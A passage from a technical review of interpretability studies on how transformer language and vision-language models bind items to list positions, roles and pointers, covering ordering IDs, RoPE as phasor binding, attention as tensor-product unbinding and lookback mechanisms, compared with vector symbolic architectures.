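Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the numbers directly. Each text made seven statements, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the" for the model to complete. They collected the vector for the box's letter in that last phrase over 1,000 texts and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the first direction arranged the boxes by their order in the text, regardless of their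 letters. They call a box's number in this order its ordering ID, and the few directions that hold it a low-rank subspace.

They then edited the vector for the first box in the question by adding steps of a fixed size along the ordering direction. In one text the boxes held, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone". Two and three steps both gave "map". Four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat", so the coat never came up. Dai and colleagues explain that each list position covers a range along the direction, so a fixed step can land in the same range twice or skip one. Over many texts, each object's average score peaked at about the right number of steps. Similar edits worked on Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code.

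Encoding list positions as points along a line is unusual for a VSA. VSA role vectors are usually random and nearly at right angles to each other, so "second" is no more like "third" than like "seventh". On a line, each position is closest to its neighbours, so a model that misreads a position should tend to pick a neighbouring item.

The edits change the number in the question, which makes the model look up a different object. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the edits don't explain how the model numbers the boxes and objects while it reads the statements.

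### Order and token position

"Position" here can mean a token's position, which is the number of tokens before it, or its order, which is the number of earlier items of the same kind. The two usually increase together, so Dai and colleagues had to separate them.

One test added filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text, which moves every box to a later token position but leaves the first box first. Values along the ordering direction correlated strongly with the order of the boxes and almost not at all with the length of the filler. Another test padded the text by repeating a dummy statement about one box, so that the second box in one text and the third box in another had the same token position. The vectors still spread out by order.

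This removes an apparent conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that binding tags don't depend on position. They moved tokens without changing the vectors, so a tag that means "second" would still mean "second" after the move. Both results fit a model that stores a count in its token vectors and later compares those counts rather than the token positions.

The count also appears when the text doesn't relate the items. Dai and colleagues rewrote some texts to mention an apple and Box E in the same order as before, but without saying that the apple was in the box. The correlation between the objects' numbers and the boxes' numbers fell only slightly. So the direction mainly records the order of mention, and anyone who paired items by matching numbers would wrongly place the apple in Box E.

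The index reflects more than a count of list positions, though. In texts where several objects shared a box, objects still tended to lie closer to their own box than to other boxes along the ordering direction. A threshold on this distance could identify the bound pairs much better than a threshold on distance along any other component.

### Three ways to find an item

Counting works well with two or three items, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubted that it could explain retrieval from a long list. They wrote three possible mechanisms as causal models, which are small programs that each store one variable.

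- The positional mechanism stores the number of the group that the question is about, and returns the answer from that group.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, and returns the item that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, and returns that item if it is in the text.

All three give the right answer on an ordinary question, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts for activation patching to tell them apart. In their example, the first text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

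| What the copied vector holds | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| "the second group" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can take in information about Tim, so when asked about Tim, the model can find "tea" by matching the name. Finding who loves tea is harder because "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. Instead, the "tea" token in the sentence can pick up an address for "Tim", the "tea" token in the question can copy that address, and the last token can use it to attend to "Tim".

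The table doesn't show whether patching copies a pointer to "pie" or the word "pie", because both would give the same answer. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first text. Gemma-2-2B didn't answer "cod" after patching at the usual layer, but it did after patching one layer later. The vector evidently holds a pointer at first and the word itself only afterwards. The second result also shows that the model can answer with a word absent from the text, so that absence alone can't explain the first result.

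Blocking attention gives separate evidence that the lexical and reflexive routes differ. On questions whose answer comes first in its group, preventing the question's word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. On lexical questions, accuracy was still 90 per cent when the question's word could not attend to any item in the list at any layer. We would expect this if the lexical route needs only the word in the question, while the reflexive route must first collect an address.

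### How the mixture changes along the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these tests on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used two tasks with all nine models, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. They used eight more with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, about subjects such as laboratory experiments and sports events. Most tasks had three items in each group, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument, and the main experiments used lists of twenty groups.

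The positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at the two ends of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. For the rest, models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on a mixture of the two when it was in between.

Many answers in the middle of the list matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered around the item the positional mechanism would have picked and became rarer with distance from it. This is what one would expect if position numbers lie on a line and the model reads them imprecisely. Linear probes showed the same pattern. They recognised the first and last groups easily but confused the middle ones, more so in longer lists.

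Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether token position caused the blur, since longer lists also contain more tokens. They added filler to shorter lists until each had as many tokens as a list of twenty. The results still followed the number of groups, which again points to order. However, when they spread 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

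### Predicting the answers

The three mechanisms can all contribute to one answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them in a formula. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref(i_R) · 1(i = i_R)

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies along the list. The expression 1(i = i_L) equals 1 for the group that the lexical mechanism picks and 0 for all others. The positional term therefore spreads over neighbouring groups, while each of the other two terms is concentrated on a single group.

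They fitted the weights on the music task in Gemma-2-2B, using 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of twenty. They used 70 per cent of the combinations for fitting and half of the rest for testing. The table shows how closely the predicted probabilities match the model's own, where 1 means identical. The columns show the answer's place within its group.

| Version of the formula | First | Middle | Last |
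|---|---|---|---|
| all three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| all three, positional term a sharp peak | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| positional bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| positional sharp peak only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

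Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the gap between their full formula, which averages 0.95, and the older view that the model uses one exact list number, which averages 0.44 and does worse than a uniform guess. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older view, which puts all the probability on one group, so each near miss lowers its score sharply. If the same positional signal can spread over neighbouring groups, it reaches 0.69 to 0.84 without the other two signals. The positional signal is therefore less precise than earlier work assumed, but it still explains a good deal.

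The full formula did almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.92 to 0.94 on the same task. The formula describes what happens when an experimenter makes the three signals point to different groups, which they don't do in ordinary text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues pointed the positional signal and one of the others at the same group, Gemma-2-2B consistently chose that group. The mechanisms may therefore back one another up, with the sharp signals correcting the vague positional one.

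The lexical signal matters most for the comparison with VSAs because it requires the vector for "ale" to contain information about Ann, much as direct binding does. Here too, patching copies the whole vector, so it doesn't show how the model combined the vector's contents.

### Places in a picture

Objects in an image have locations instead of positions in a list. A vision–language model cuts an image into patches, a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a language model reads those vectors as tokens alongside the text. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of six coloured shapes with a caption that described five of them, so the model had to describe the sixth. Around layers 19 and 20, the vectors of the caption's last token grouped by the sixth shape's location. From about layer 23, they grouped by its colour and form. The model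 seems to work out the shape's location first and then use it to look up the colour and form.

To test this, they first averaged the difference between the attention keys of the patches at two places over many images. They then showed the model four shapes in a two-by-two grid, asked for the colour of one, and added this difference to the keys at one place and subtracted it from the keys at the other. Doing this in layers 21 to 28 made the model report the colour of the shape at the other place 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of places. One averaged vector worked whatever the shapes and colours were, so the model appears to add the place index, as it does a binding tag.

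Poor place information also seems to cause binding errors. With sixteen shapes in a grid, the model found the missing one 79 per cent of the time when the shapes were mostly distinct and 59 per cent of the time when they shared colours and forms. In the harder images, Assouel and her co-authors replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with the average vector for the same place in the easier images. Accuracy rose to 70 per cent, recovering about half the loss.

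In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) traced the place index mainly to the vision encoder. They tested five models on images with three objects in a row or column. A linear probe trained on the objects' patches read their order almost perfectly, and it also gave consistent answers on the empty background, in strips that lined up with the objects. Swapping whole strips between images reliably changed the model's answer, but swapping only the object patches did not.

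This differs from text, where researchers usually find the ordering ID on an item's own token or the ones beside it. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's ordering information, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and the language model formed its own ordering on the object patches in its middle layers. The model may therefore have a general tendency to number items, which it relies on less when the encoder has already located them.

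They also strengthened the signal in ordinary photographs by adding the probe's directions to every patch. When they chose the best strength for each question, this corrected 40 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's spatial errors and 54 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Random directions corrected 10 and 13 per cent, presumably in part because choosing the best of several strengths helps any direction. A probe trained on left and right corrected errors about above and below nearly as well as a probe trained on above and below, so the code may be closer to "first, second, third" than to coordinates.

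Training on images may make a model less dependent on list position. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that image training shifts the dominant binding strategy from ordinal position to content, and that pretrained vision–language models rely more on content than their text-only counterparts.

### Rotation as phasor binding

So far the numbers look like added labels. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many language models now use. RoPE makes it harder to distinguish transformers from VSAs because it multiplies content by position, and the multiplication has an exact inverse.

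RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take one pair and write it as a complex number, so that the query is q = q_1 + i·q_2 and the key is k = k_1 + i·k_2. Let θ be the angle per token. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the rotation gives

q → q·e^(imθ) and k → k·e^(inθ)

The dot product of two pairs is the real part of one complex number times the conjugate of the other. The conjugate, written k* for k, reverses the sign of the angle. The pair therefore contributes

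Re[q·e^(imθ) · k*·e^(−inθ)] = Re[q·k*·e^(i(m−n)θ)]

to the attention score, as *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) also sets out. Only the distance m − n remains. For example, let q = k = 1 and θ = 30°. A key at position 2 turns by 60° and a query at position 5 by 150°, so they are 90° apart and the score is 0. If ten tokens of filler come first, both turn by another 300° and the score is still 0.

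The phasor form of HRR also binds by adding angles and, as Kleyko and colleagues note, unbinds by multiplying by the conjugate. In RoPE, e^(inθ) is a phasor that stands for position n, and k·e^(inθ) binds the key's content to it. Multiplying by the conjugate gives

k·e^(inθ) · e^(−inθ) = k

which is exact for any k, because the position phasor has magnitude one even if the content doesn't.

RoPE also generates its position vectors the way one VSA method does. *Real-Valued Hyperdimensional Sequence Representations with Hadamard Product Binding and Shift Equivariance* (2026) describes a method that makes position vectors by repeatedly binding a base vector to itself, so each Fourier component rotates by its own fixed angle per position. RoPE does the same, since (e^(iθ))^n = e^(inθ), with a different θ for each pair of dimensions. The VSA method also allows fractional positions because, as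 *Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a phasor can be raised to any real power.

### Why the rotation isn't a learned role

Every attention head with RoPE thus performs a VSA multiplication, but the designers built it in. They choose the rotation angles before training starts, and the model can learn only what to place in each pair of dimensions. RoPE is therefore not evidence that training discovers this kind of binding.

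The rotation also affects only the attention score. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that the values, which carry information from one token to another, don't rotate. The head never adds rotated keys into one vector, so it never has to separate them again, which is what multiplication does in a VSA. It also doesn't recover k. The query's rotation cancels part of the key's rotation, and the head then sums over all the pairs to get a single score.

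Above all, the rotation binds content to a token position rather than to a role. In "a red square and a blue circle", it binds "blue" to position 5 and "circle" to position 6, if each word is one token and positions start at 0. These bindings don't specify that the circle is blue. An attention head could use the fact that the two words are one token apart, but that distance changes in "a circle that someone has painted blue". A role such as "colour of the second object" would have to stay the same in both sentences. The rotation can't represent nesting either, because turning by two steps and then three is the same as turning by five. The second item of the third list would get the same phasor as the third item of the second list.

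Models can learn to use the rotation in different ways, and Barbero and colleagues examined how Gemma 7B uses it. Its fastest pairs turn by one radian per token, so moving a key by three tokens almost reverses its direction. Its slowest turn by about a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, so the rotations of two tokens 1,000 places apart differ by a tenth of a radian. This reduces the dot product of otherwise aligned pairs by only half a per cent. Gemma's queries and keys are largest, on average, in the slowest pairs. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these pairs carry meaning. If so, the model keeps most content where the rotation barely changes it.

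A few heads use the fast pairs, mostly to attend to a fixed distance. The simplest construction gives every token the same key k and makes the query the same vector turned back by one step, q = k·e^(−iθ). The score becomes |k|²·cos((m − n − 1)θ), which is largest when n = m − 1, so the head attends to the previous token. That could help connect "blue" with a circle right after it, and the model could pass the result on in its token vectors, which would then hold the lasting link instead of the rotation.

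### From token position to a count

An ordering ID stays in the residual stream but RoPE's rotation doesn't, so the model has to compute the ID from whatever positional information it gets. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, provide evidence that RoPE helps the model do this. They repeated the three-way patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks, with lists of twenty. Thirteen of the models apply RoPE the same way in every layer, while nine newer ones vary it between layers or leave it out of some. Among answers that fit one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism had the largest share in all thirteen models that apply RoPE uniformly. In the other nine, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share.

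The ratio of positional answers to the other two kinds combined was at least 0.59 in the uniform models and at most 0.53 in the hybrids. Because this gap is narrow and the models also differ in size, data and much else, Enouen and Galhotra turned to three small models of 665 million parameters that other researchers had trained with the same settings apart from attention and position encoding. On the boxes task, they measured the ratio again and trained linear probes on the vectors of the answer tokens. The figures below are for models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

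| Where the model uses RoPE | Positional ratio | Probe for list number | Probe for paired object |
|---|---|---|---|
| every layer, all with full view of the text | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| every layer, half of them seeing only nearby tokens | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| only the layers that see nearby tokens | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Limiting how far some layers could attend had little effect on the probes and didn't reduce the positional ratio. Removing the rotation from the layers that attend to the whole text halved the ratio and made the list number harder to read, but the paired object stayed just as easy to read. So these models seem to track list position partly through long-range rotation. They don't depend on it entirely, since without it a probe could still tell twenty list numbers apart 83 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

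The choice also affects behaviour. Enouen and Galhotra hid four values in a long text, each under a key of four hyphenated words, and asked for one of them. The model with RoPE everywhere scored 97 per cent when the keys had no words in common and 85 per cent when they shared two of the four. The model with RoPE only in its local layers scored 88 and 57 per cent. But on another test, which asked for all the values under one key and had no rival keys, the second model scored 81 per cent and the first scored 35.

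Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to the shift from order to content, since a model that searches by content can confuse similar keys, while their list numbers still differ. That can only be part of the explanation, because a model that uses list numbers also has to recognise the key in the question before it can look for the right number.

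## Attention as a pointer

A model can use tags and list numbers only if something in it can match them, and attention is the obvious candidate. Attention matches a query to a key and copies the value, much as a computer program follows a pointer, which is a memory cell that holds the address of another. This also resembles unbinding, which takes a role and returns its filler, and for a simplified form of attention the two operations are the same.

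### The tensor product inside attention

Leaving aside a scaling constant, a head with query q returns

y = Σ_j α_j v_j, where α_j = exp(k_j·q) / Σ_l exp(k_l·q)

The exponential and the division make up an operation called the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show what happens without it. Each value's weight is then just its score, and the sum rearranges into

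y = Σ_j v_j (k_j·q) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q = Sq

Each v_j k_jᵀ is the outer product of a value and a key, so S is a tensor product representation with keys as roles and values as fillers. Multiplying S by q is unbinding. With the keys from the earlier worked example, square = (1,0) and circle = (1,1), S is the same table, and the query (1,−1) again returns red.

An attention head could learn the dual vectors that exact unbinding requires. It computes queries and keys with different matrices, so the word "square" in a question can produce the query (1,−1) even though "square" in the text produced the key (1,0). One fixed query matrix can produce the dual vector for every shape, as long as the shapes' keys are linearly independent.

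Schlag and colleagues used the derivation to connect "linear" transformers, which replace the softmax with something simpler, to networks that Schmidhuber described in the early 1990s. In those, one network writes the weights of another by adding outer products. A later review, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), describes the result as a learnable version of Smolensky's tensor product. The main difference is that these networks learn all the vectors, whereas in Smolensky's scheme a designer who already knows the structure chooses the roles and fillers.

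A network of this kind can add each token's outer product to S and then discard the token, so its memory never grows. But, as is usual with tensor products, the pairs interfere once they outnumber the entries in a key. Schlag and colleagues trained single heads with 64-number keys to store between 20 and 600 random pairs and then recall one. The simplest linear version began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Versions that first expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers began to fail when the number of pairs neared the length of the expanded key. Ordinary softmax attention did better than all of them, though it was also hard to train fully with more than 500 pairs.

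### What the softmax changes

In the earlier example, adding a third shape, triangle = (0,1), made a query for the square's colour return red minus green. The softmax avoids this error with the same three keys. The query (5,−5) points in the same direction as before but is longer. Its scores for square, circle and triangle are 5, 0 and −5. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the head returns almost pure red.

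The keys therefore no longer have to be linearly independent. Each key only has to score higher than all the others on some query. Even in two dimensions, any number of keys can meet this condition if they lie on a circle, although keys that are close together need longer query vectors to separate them. The head now selects one stored value and copies it, whereas the linear version computed a weighted sum and relied on the unwanted terms to cancel.

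The softmax also prevents the head from compressing its memory into S. The weights depend on the query, so the model has to keep every key and value until the query arrives. If keys and values have 64 numbers each, S has 4,096 entries regardless of the text's length. An ordinary head's cache grows by 128 numbers per token, so it is larger than S after 32 tokens.

The two kinds of memory also handle changed facts differently. Schlag and colleagues improved linear attention by letting it correct old entries. Before writing a new value v under key k, the network reads the old value, v̄ = Sk, and then updates the table:

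S ← S + β(v − v̄)kᵀ

where β is a learned number between 0 and 1. (The full version transforms the keys first.) If the keys have length one and lie at right angles, β = 1 erases the old value completely and puts the new one in its place. On a standard text-prediction benchmark, this reduced the perplexity of their larger model, a measure of error, from 33.0 to 31.5, against 29.6 for an ordinary transformer. Such a network really does use unbinding as a step in its own computation, because its designers put it there. An ordinary transformer can't edit its cache at all. That fits Oh and Demberg's finding that models asked to swap the contents of two boxes leave the stored pairs alone and redirect the query.

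### What is built in and what the model learns

Every transformer pairs keys with values by design, because it computes k_j and v_j from the same token's vector. When a query matches k_j, attention retrieves v_j. But this pairs only information that is already in one vector. In "a red square", the value at "square" can include "red" only if an earlier layer has moved "red" there. Alternatively, both tokens can carry matching tags. Either way, the model has to do some binding before the built-in pairing can help answer questions about the scene.

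Training determines what goes into the keys and queries, and it doesn't always produce addresses for roles. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test of human working memory. At each step, a small transformer received an instruction to store or ignore, the name of one of two registers, and a symbol. It had to report whether the symbol matched the one last stored in that register. The trained models formed keys that combined the instruction, the register and the symbol. The query determined which register the model read from, and keys with "ignore" received only about 0.4 per cent of the relevant layer's attention. But when the two registers shared no symbols, the models could succeed without keeping track of the registers, and the mechanism did not appear.

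In large language models, the match between a query and a key depends on several things. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates them by comparing averages of the outer product qkᵀ. To isolate order in Llama 3.1-8B, for example, the paper averages qkᵀ over boxes whose position in the list matches that of the object in the question, then subtracts the average over boxes whose position doesn't match. The remaining directions are those in which a match of order raises the score.

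Order took up two or three dimensions of the queries and keys, and word identity usually took up nine or ten. Swapping either component between the correct box's key and another box's key moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random components of the same size did almost nothing. Part of the score remained unexplained, and the method can find only features the researcher thought to look for. Still, the results agree well with the mixture of positional and lexical retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues inferred from the models' answers.

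### Lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) gives the most complete account of such pointers in a large model. It uses stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

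In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies one piece of information, the source reference, to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, and it is stored beside content that may be useful later, the payload. The copy at the later token is the pointer. The pointer produces a query that matches a key produced by the address, so attention copies the payload to the later token. The address and pointer needn't be identical, as long as the dot product of the query and key is high.

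According to Prakash and colleagues, answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks in a row, with ordering IDs as the references:

1. The model numbers the names, the containers and the drinks in order of appearance.
2. It copies the numbers of Carla and the cup to the "coffee" token. These form the address, and the payload is the number of the drink itself, which is 2.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their numbers to the last token as a pointer. The match brings back the payload, "drink 2".
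4. "Drink 2" now serves as a pointer in its turn. It matches the number stored at the "coffee" token, and this time the payload is the word "coffee".

The researchers tested each step by patching vectors in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. The clearest test concerns the last step. The second story in each pair reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is, say, "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the last token's vector from this run into the original, where the right answer is "coffee". When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The copied vector must therefore have held "the first drink" rather than a specific word. When they copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea"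 in all 80 cases, so by then it had retrieved the word.

| Vectors replaced | Answer to the original story | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| last token | the drink in the place the other story points to | 34–52 |
| last token | the other story's own drink | after 56 |
| the two drinks, with the same words but exchanged numbers | the other drink | 33–38 |
| names and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | the other drink | 20–34 |
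| names and containers, with the drinks' vectors free to change | mostly unchanged | – |

The bottom two rows are good evidence that the model makes two copies. Changing the numbers of the names and containers redirects the model only if the researchers stop the change from reaching the drinks. Otherwise the address and the pointer both change and still match.

A third lookback also depended on matching copies. Some stories add that one character can see the other's actions, which changes what that character should believe. Prakash and colleagues patched in vectors from a story with the opposite statement. Replacing the statement's vectors worked at layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In between, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards. We would expect this gap if the model had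 already split the information into an address and a pointer but not yet matched them. It is less certain what this lookback retrieves, but the researchers suspect it is the number of the character being watched.

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results, and Qwen also did with three characters instead of two. These lists are still very short, and the characters, containers and drinks always appear in matching order, so a single number could often replace the three separate ordering IDs. In longer lists, the middle positions would presumably blur together, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. A lookback doesn't depend on ordering IDs, though. The address could also be a word, as when a model is asked who loves tea and uses a copied word as the address to find "Tim".

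With stories from another collection, BigToM, pointers and payloads appeared at similar layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but in substantially different subspaces. This counts against reading the addresses as fixed role vectors. In a VSA, the vector for "second drink" stays the same wherever it occurs, but the model seems to represent the same kind of information in different directions in different kinds of text, even though it serves the same function. Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags transferred between tasks with mixed success, so there may be some common code, but not one that covers every task.

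### Learning to follow variables

A pretrained model has seen so much text that it is hard to know how it acquired its pointers. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch instead. It had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and its only training data were 450,000 short programs. Each had sixteen assignments and a final line that asked for the value of one variable. For example, a program might contain

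b = 8, q = b, z = q

among other lines, and then ask for z. The model has to go from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. The chains were one to four steps long, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains, some of which branched off the relevant one.

Learning went through three phases, and training runs from five other random starting points followed much the same course. For roughly the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the model had learned that the answer is often the number on the first or second line, since the programs tend to start long chains early. Much later, accuracy jumped again, and it eventually exceeded 99.9 per cent on programs that weren't in the training data.

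To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the relevant chain and patched vectors from the changed run into the original run. In the example, the vectors that mattered were at the 8, then the "b" in "q = b", then the "q" in "z = q", and finally the z in the question. Between layers 6 and 9, attention heads copied the digit from each of these tokens to the next. One head took part in both the second and third steps, so the model doesn't use a separate head for each link.

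Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory because the token at the end of an assignment holds both the variable's name and the numerical value retrieved for it, and later tokens can look up that value by the name. They found ten directions that predict the value and 26 that predict the name. Swapping only the value directions between two runs had the intended effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87 per cent of the time. The name and the value evidently occupy largely separate parts of the vector, which suggests that the model places them side by side rather than multiplying them.

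The mechanism also worked for pairs the model hadn't seen in training. The researchers moved a tenth of the combinations of variables and numbers from the training data to the test set, and a new model did about as well as the original. They also report high accuracy on chains of up to 13 steps, provided the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines. That accuracy is less impressive if those programs also had sixteen assignments, since a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines to confuse the model.

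The model kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still mostly moved that number straight to the end in the first layers, and used the slower route only when the shortcut would fail. This made it less accurate on programs of unfamiliar length. Accuracy on answers from the first line dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, while accuracy on answers from later lines was mostly unaffected. A model can therefore have a general pointer mechanism and still fail on a simple case because another mechanism acts first.

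### Pointers to abstract variables

In the programs, the address is a name that appears in the text. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model has to work out the variables for itself. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from random words, such as "lamp river lamp" and "green tooth green", followed by an unfinished third, "cloud seven". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "cloud". Other prompts used ABB. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

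Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do this in turn.

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within an example. The second "lamp" attends to the first but copies only its position, not its identity. The vector at the third word then records "same as item one", whatever the word is.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third word of each example and copy this abstract label, which predicts that the next word will also be "same as item one".
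- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, use the label as a pointer. They attend to the first word of the unfinished example and copy "cloud".

The main evidence again comes from an answer that would be wrong for both prompts. One prompt follows ABA and ends with "cloud seven", and the other follows ABB and ends with "seven cloud", so "cloud" completes both. Yang and colleagues copied the output of heads in the early or middle layers from the second run into the first, which raised the score of "seven" relative to "cloud". Under ABB, "seven" would complete "cloud seven", so the copied vectors must have held the abstract label rather than the word. Removing the most important heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing less important heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were removed.

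The labels aren't completely abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups also contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

They also describe the retrieval heads as performing the inverse of symbol abstraction, but this is not an algebraic inverse. The abstraction heads turn "lamp" and "green" into nearly the same label, so the label alone is not enough to recover "lamp". The retrieval heads get the word back from another token that still has it.

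The same caution applies to *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026), which calls one step of a circuit in a small transformer "unbind". The task assigns colours to symbols and then defines a function by example, such as "B S D = pink blue pink", where B is blue and D is pink. The model has to apply S to new arguments, as in "A S B". In the "unbind" step, each colour in the example attends to the matching symbol left of the equals sign and copies that symbol's position, so "pink" gets the label "third". The model then matches and copies again to label the new colours with their positions in the question, and once more to output them in the example's order.

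Tang and colleagues checked this by swapping the position labels of two arguments inside the model. The main output head then attended to the other colour, but overall accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 per cent, apparently because other heads do the same job. The mechanism also depends heavily on the format. Performance fell to chance when they moved the function symbol to the front, as in "S A B".

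### The five tests

A pointer is a poor way to store several pairs in one vector. If each token's vector has one part for the address and another for the payload, as the vectors for variables and numbers roughly do in Wu and colleagues' model, adding two of them loses track of which address goes with which payload. The same happens with binding tags. Linear attention avoids this by multiplying each key by its value before adding, and an ordinary transformer avoids it by keeping the tokens separate. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on the token at the end of each line to look for a vector that held all the current assignments. The best probe recovered the complete list only 9 per cent of the time, and the value of an individual assigned variable 31 per cent of the time. If the model had built a clean tensor product of variables and values at those tokens, a linear probe should have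 done much better.

Pointers recover the filler very well when given the role. The head copies the payload, so the other pairs add no noise as long as one key scores clearly highest, and no clean-up memory is needed. Pointers also handle new fillers, as the random words and the held-out combinations of variables and numbers show. They are less flexible about roles. Tang and colleagues' model failed when a function symbol appeared in a new place, and the shortcut in Wu and colleagues' model was tied to the first line.

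Pointers have an advantage over the tensor product when a bound result is bound again. A pointer to a long phrase needs no more room than a pointer to a word, so nesting doesn't make the vectors wider. In a lookback, the payload can itself be a pointer, and the beer and coffee stories depend on this. But each lookup that depends on the result of another needs a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many of these lookups a model can chain without writing out intermediate steps. The experiments followed chains, which are simpler than the branching structure of a sentence.

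The evidence that the model itself carries out these operations is stronger than the evidence that it computes any inverse. Researchers have found layers where the address and the pointer form, heads that match them, and layers where the payload arrives. Changing any of these affects the answer in the predicted way.

### Is a pointer a binding spread over two tokens?

A defender of the VSA picture can reply that all this is role–filler binding under another name. The address is the role, the payload is the filler, and the query retrieves the filler by its role. Schlag and colleagues write that roles and fillers "directly translate into keys and values", and Tang and colleagues call their circuit a form of role–filler separation.

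The reply can even bring back the softmax. The exponential has the expansion

exp(k·q) = 1 + k·q + (k·q)²/2 + (k·q)³/6 + …

and each power is itself a dot product. For example, (k·q)² is the dot product of k⊗k with q⊗q. The whole series is therefore the dot product of two infinitely long vectors, φ(k) and φ(q), and apart from the division, softmax attention computes

(Σ_j v_j φ(k_j)ᵀ) φ(q)

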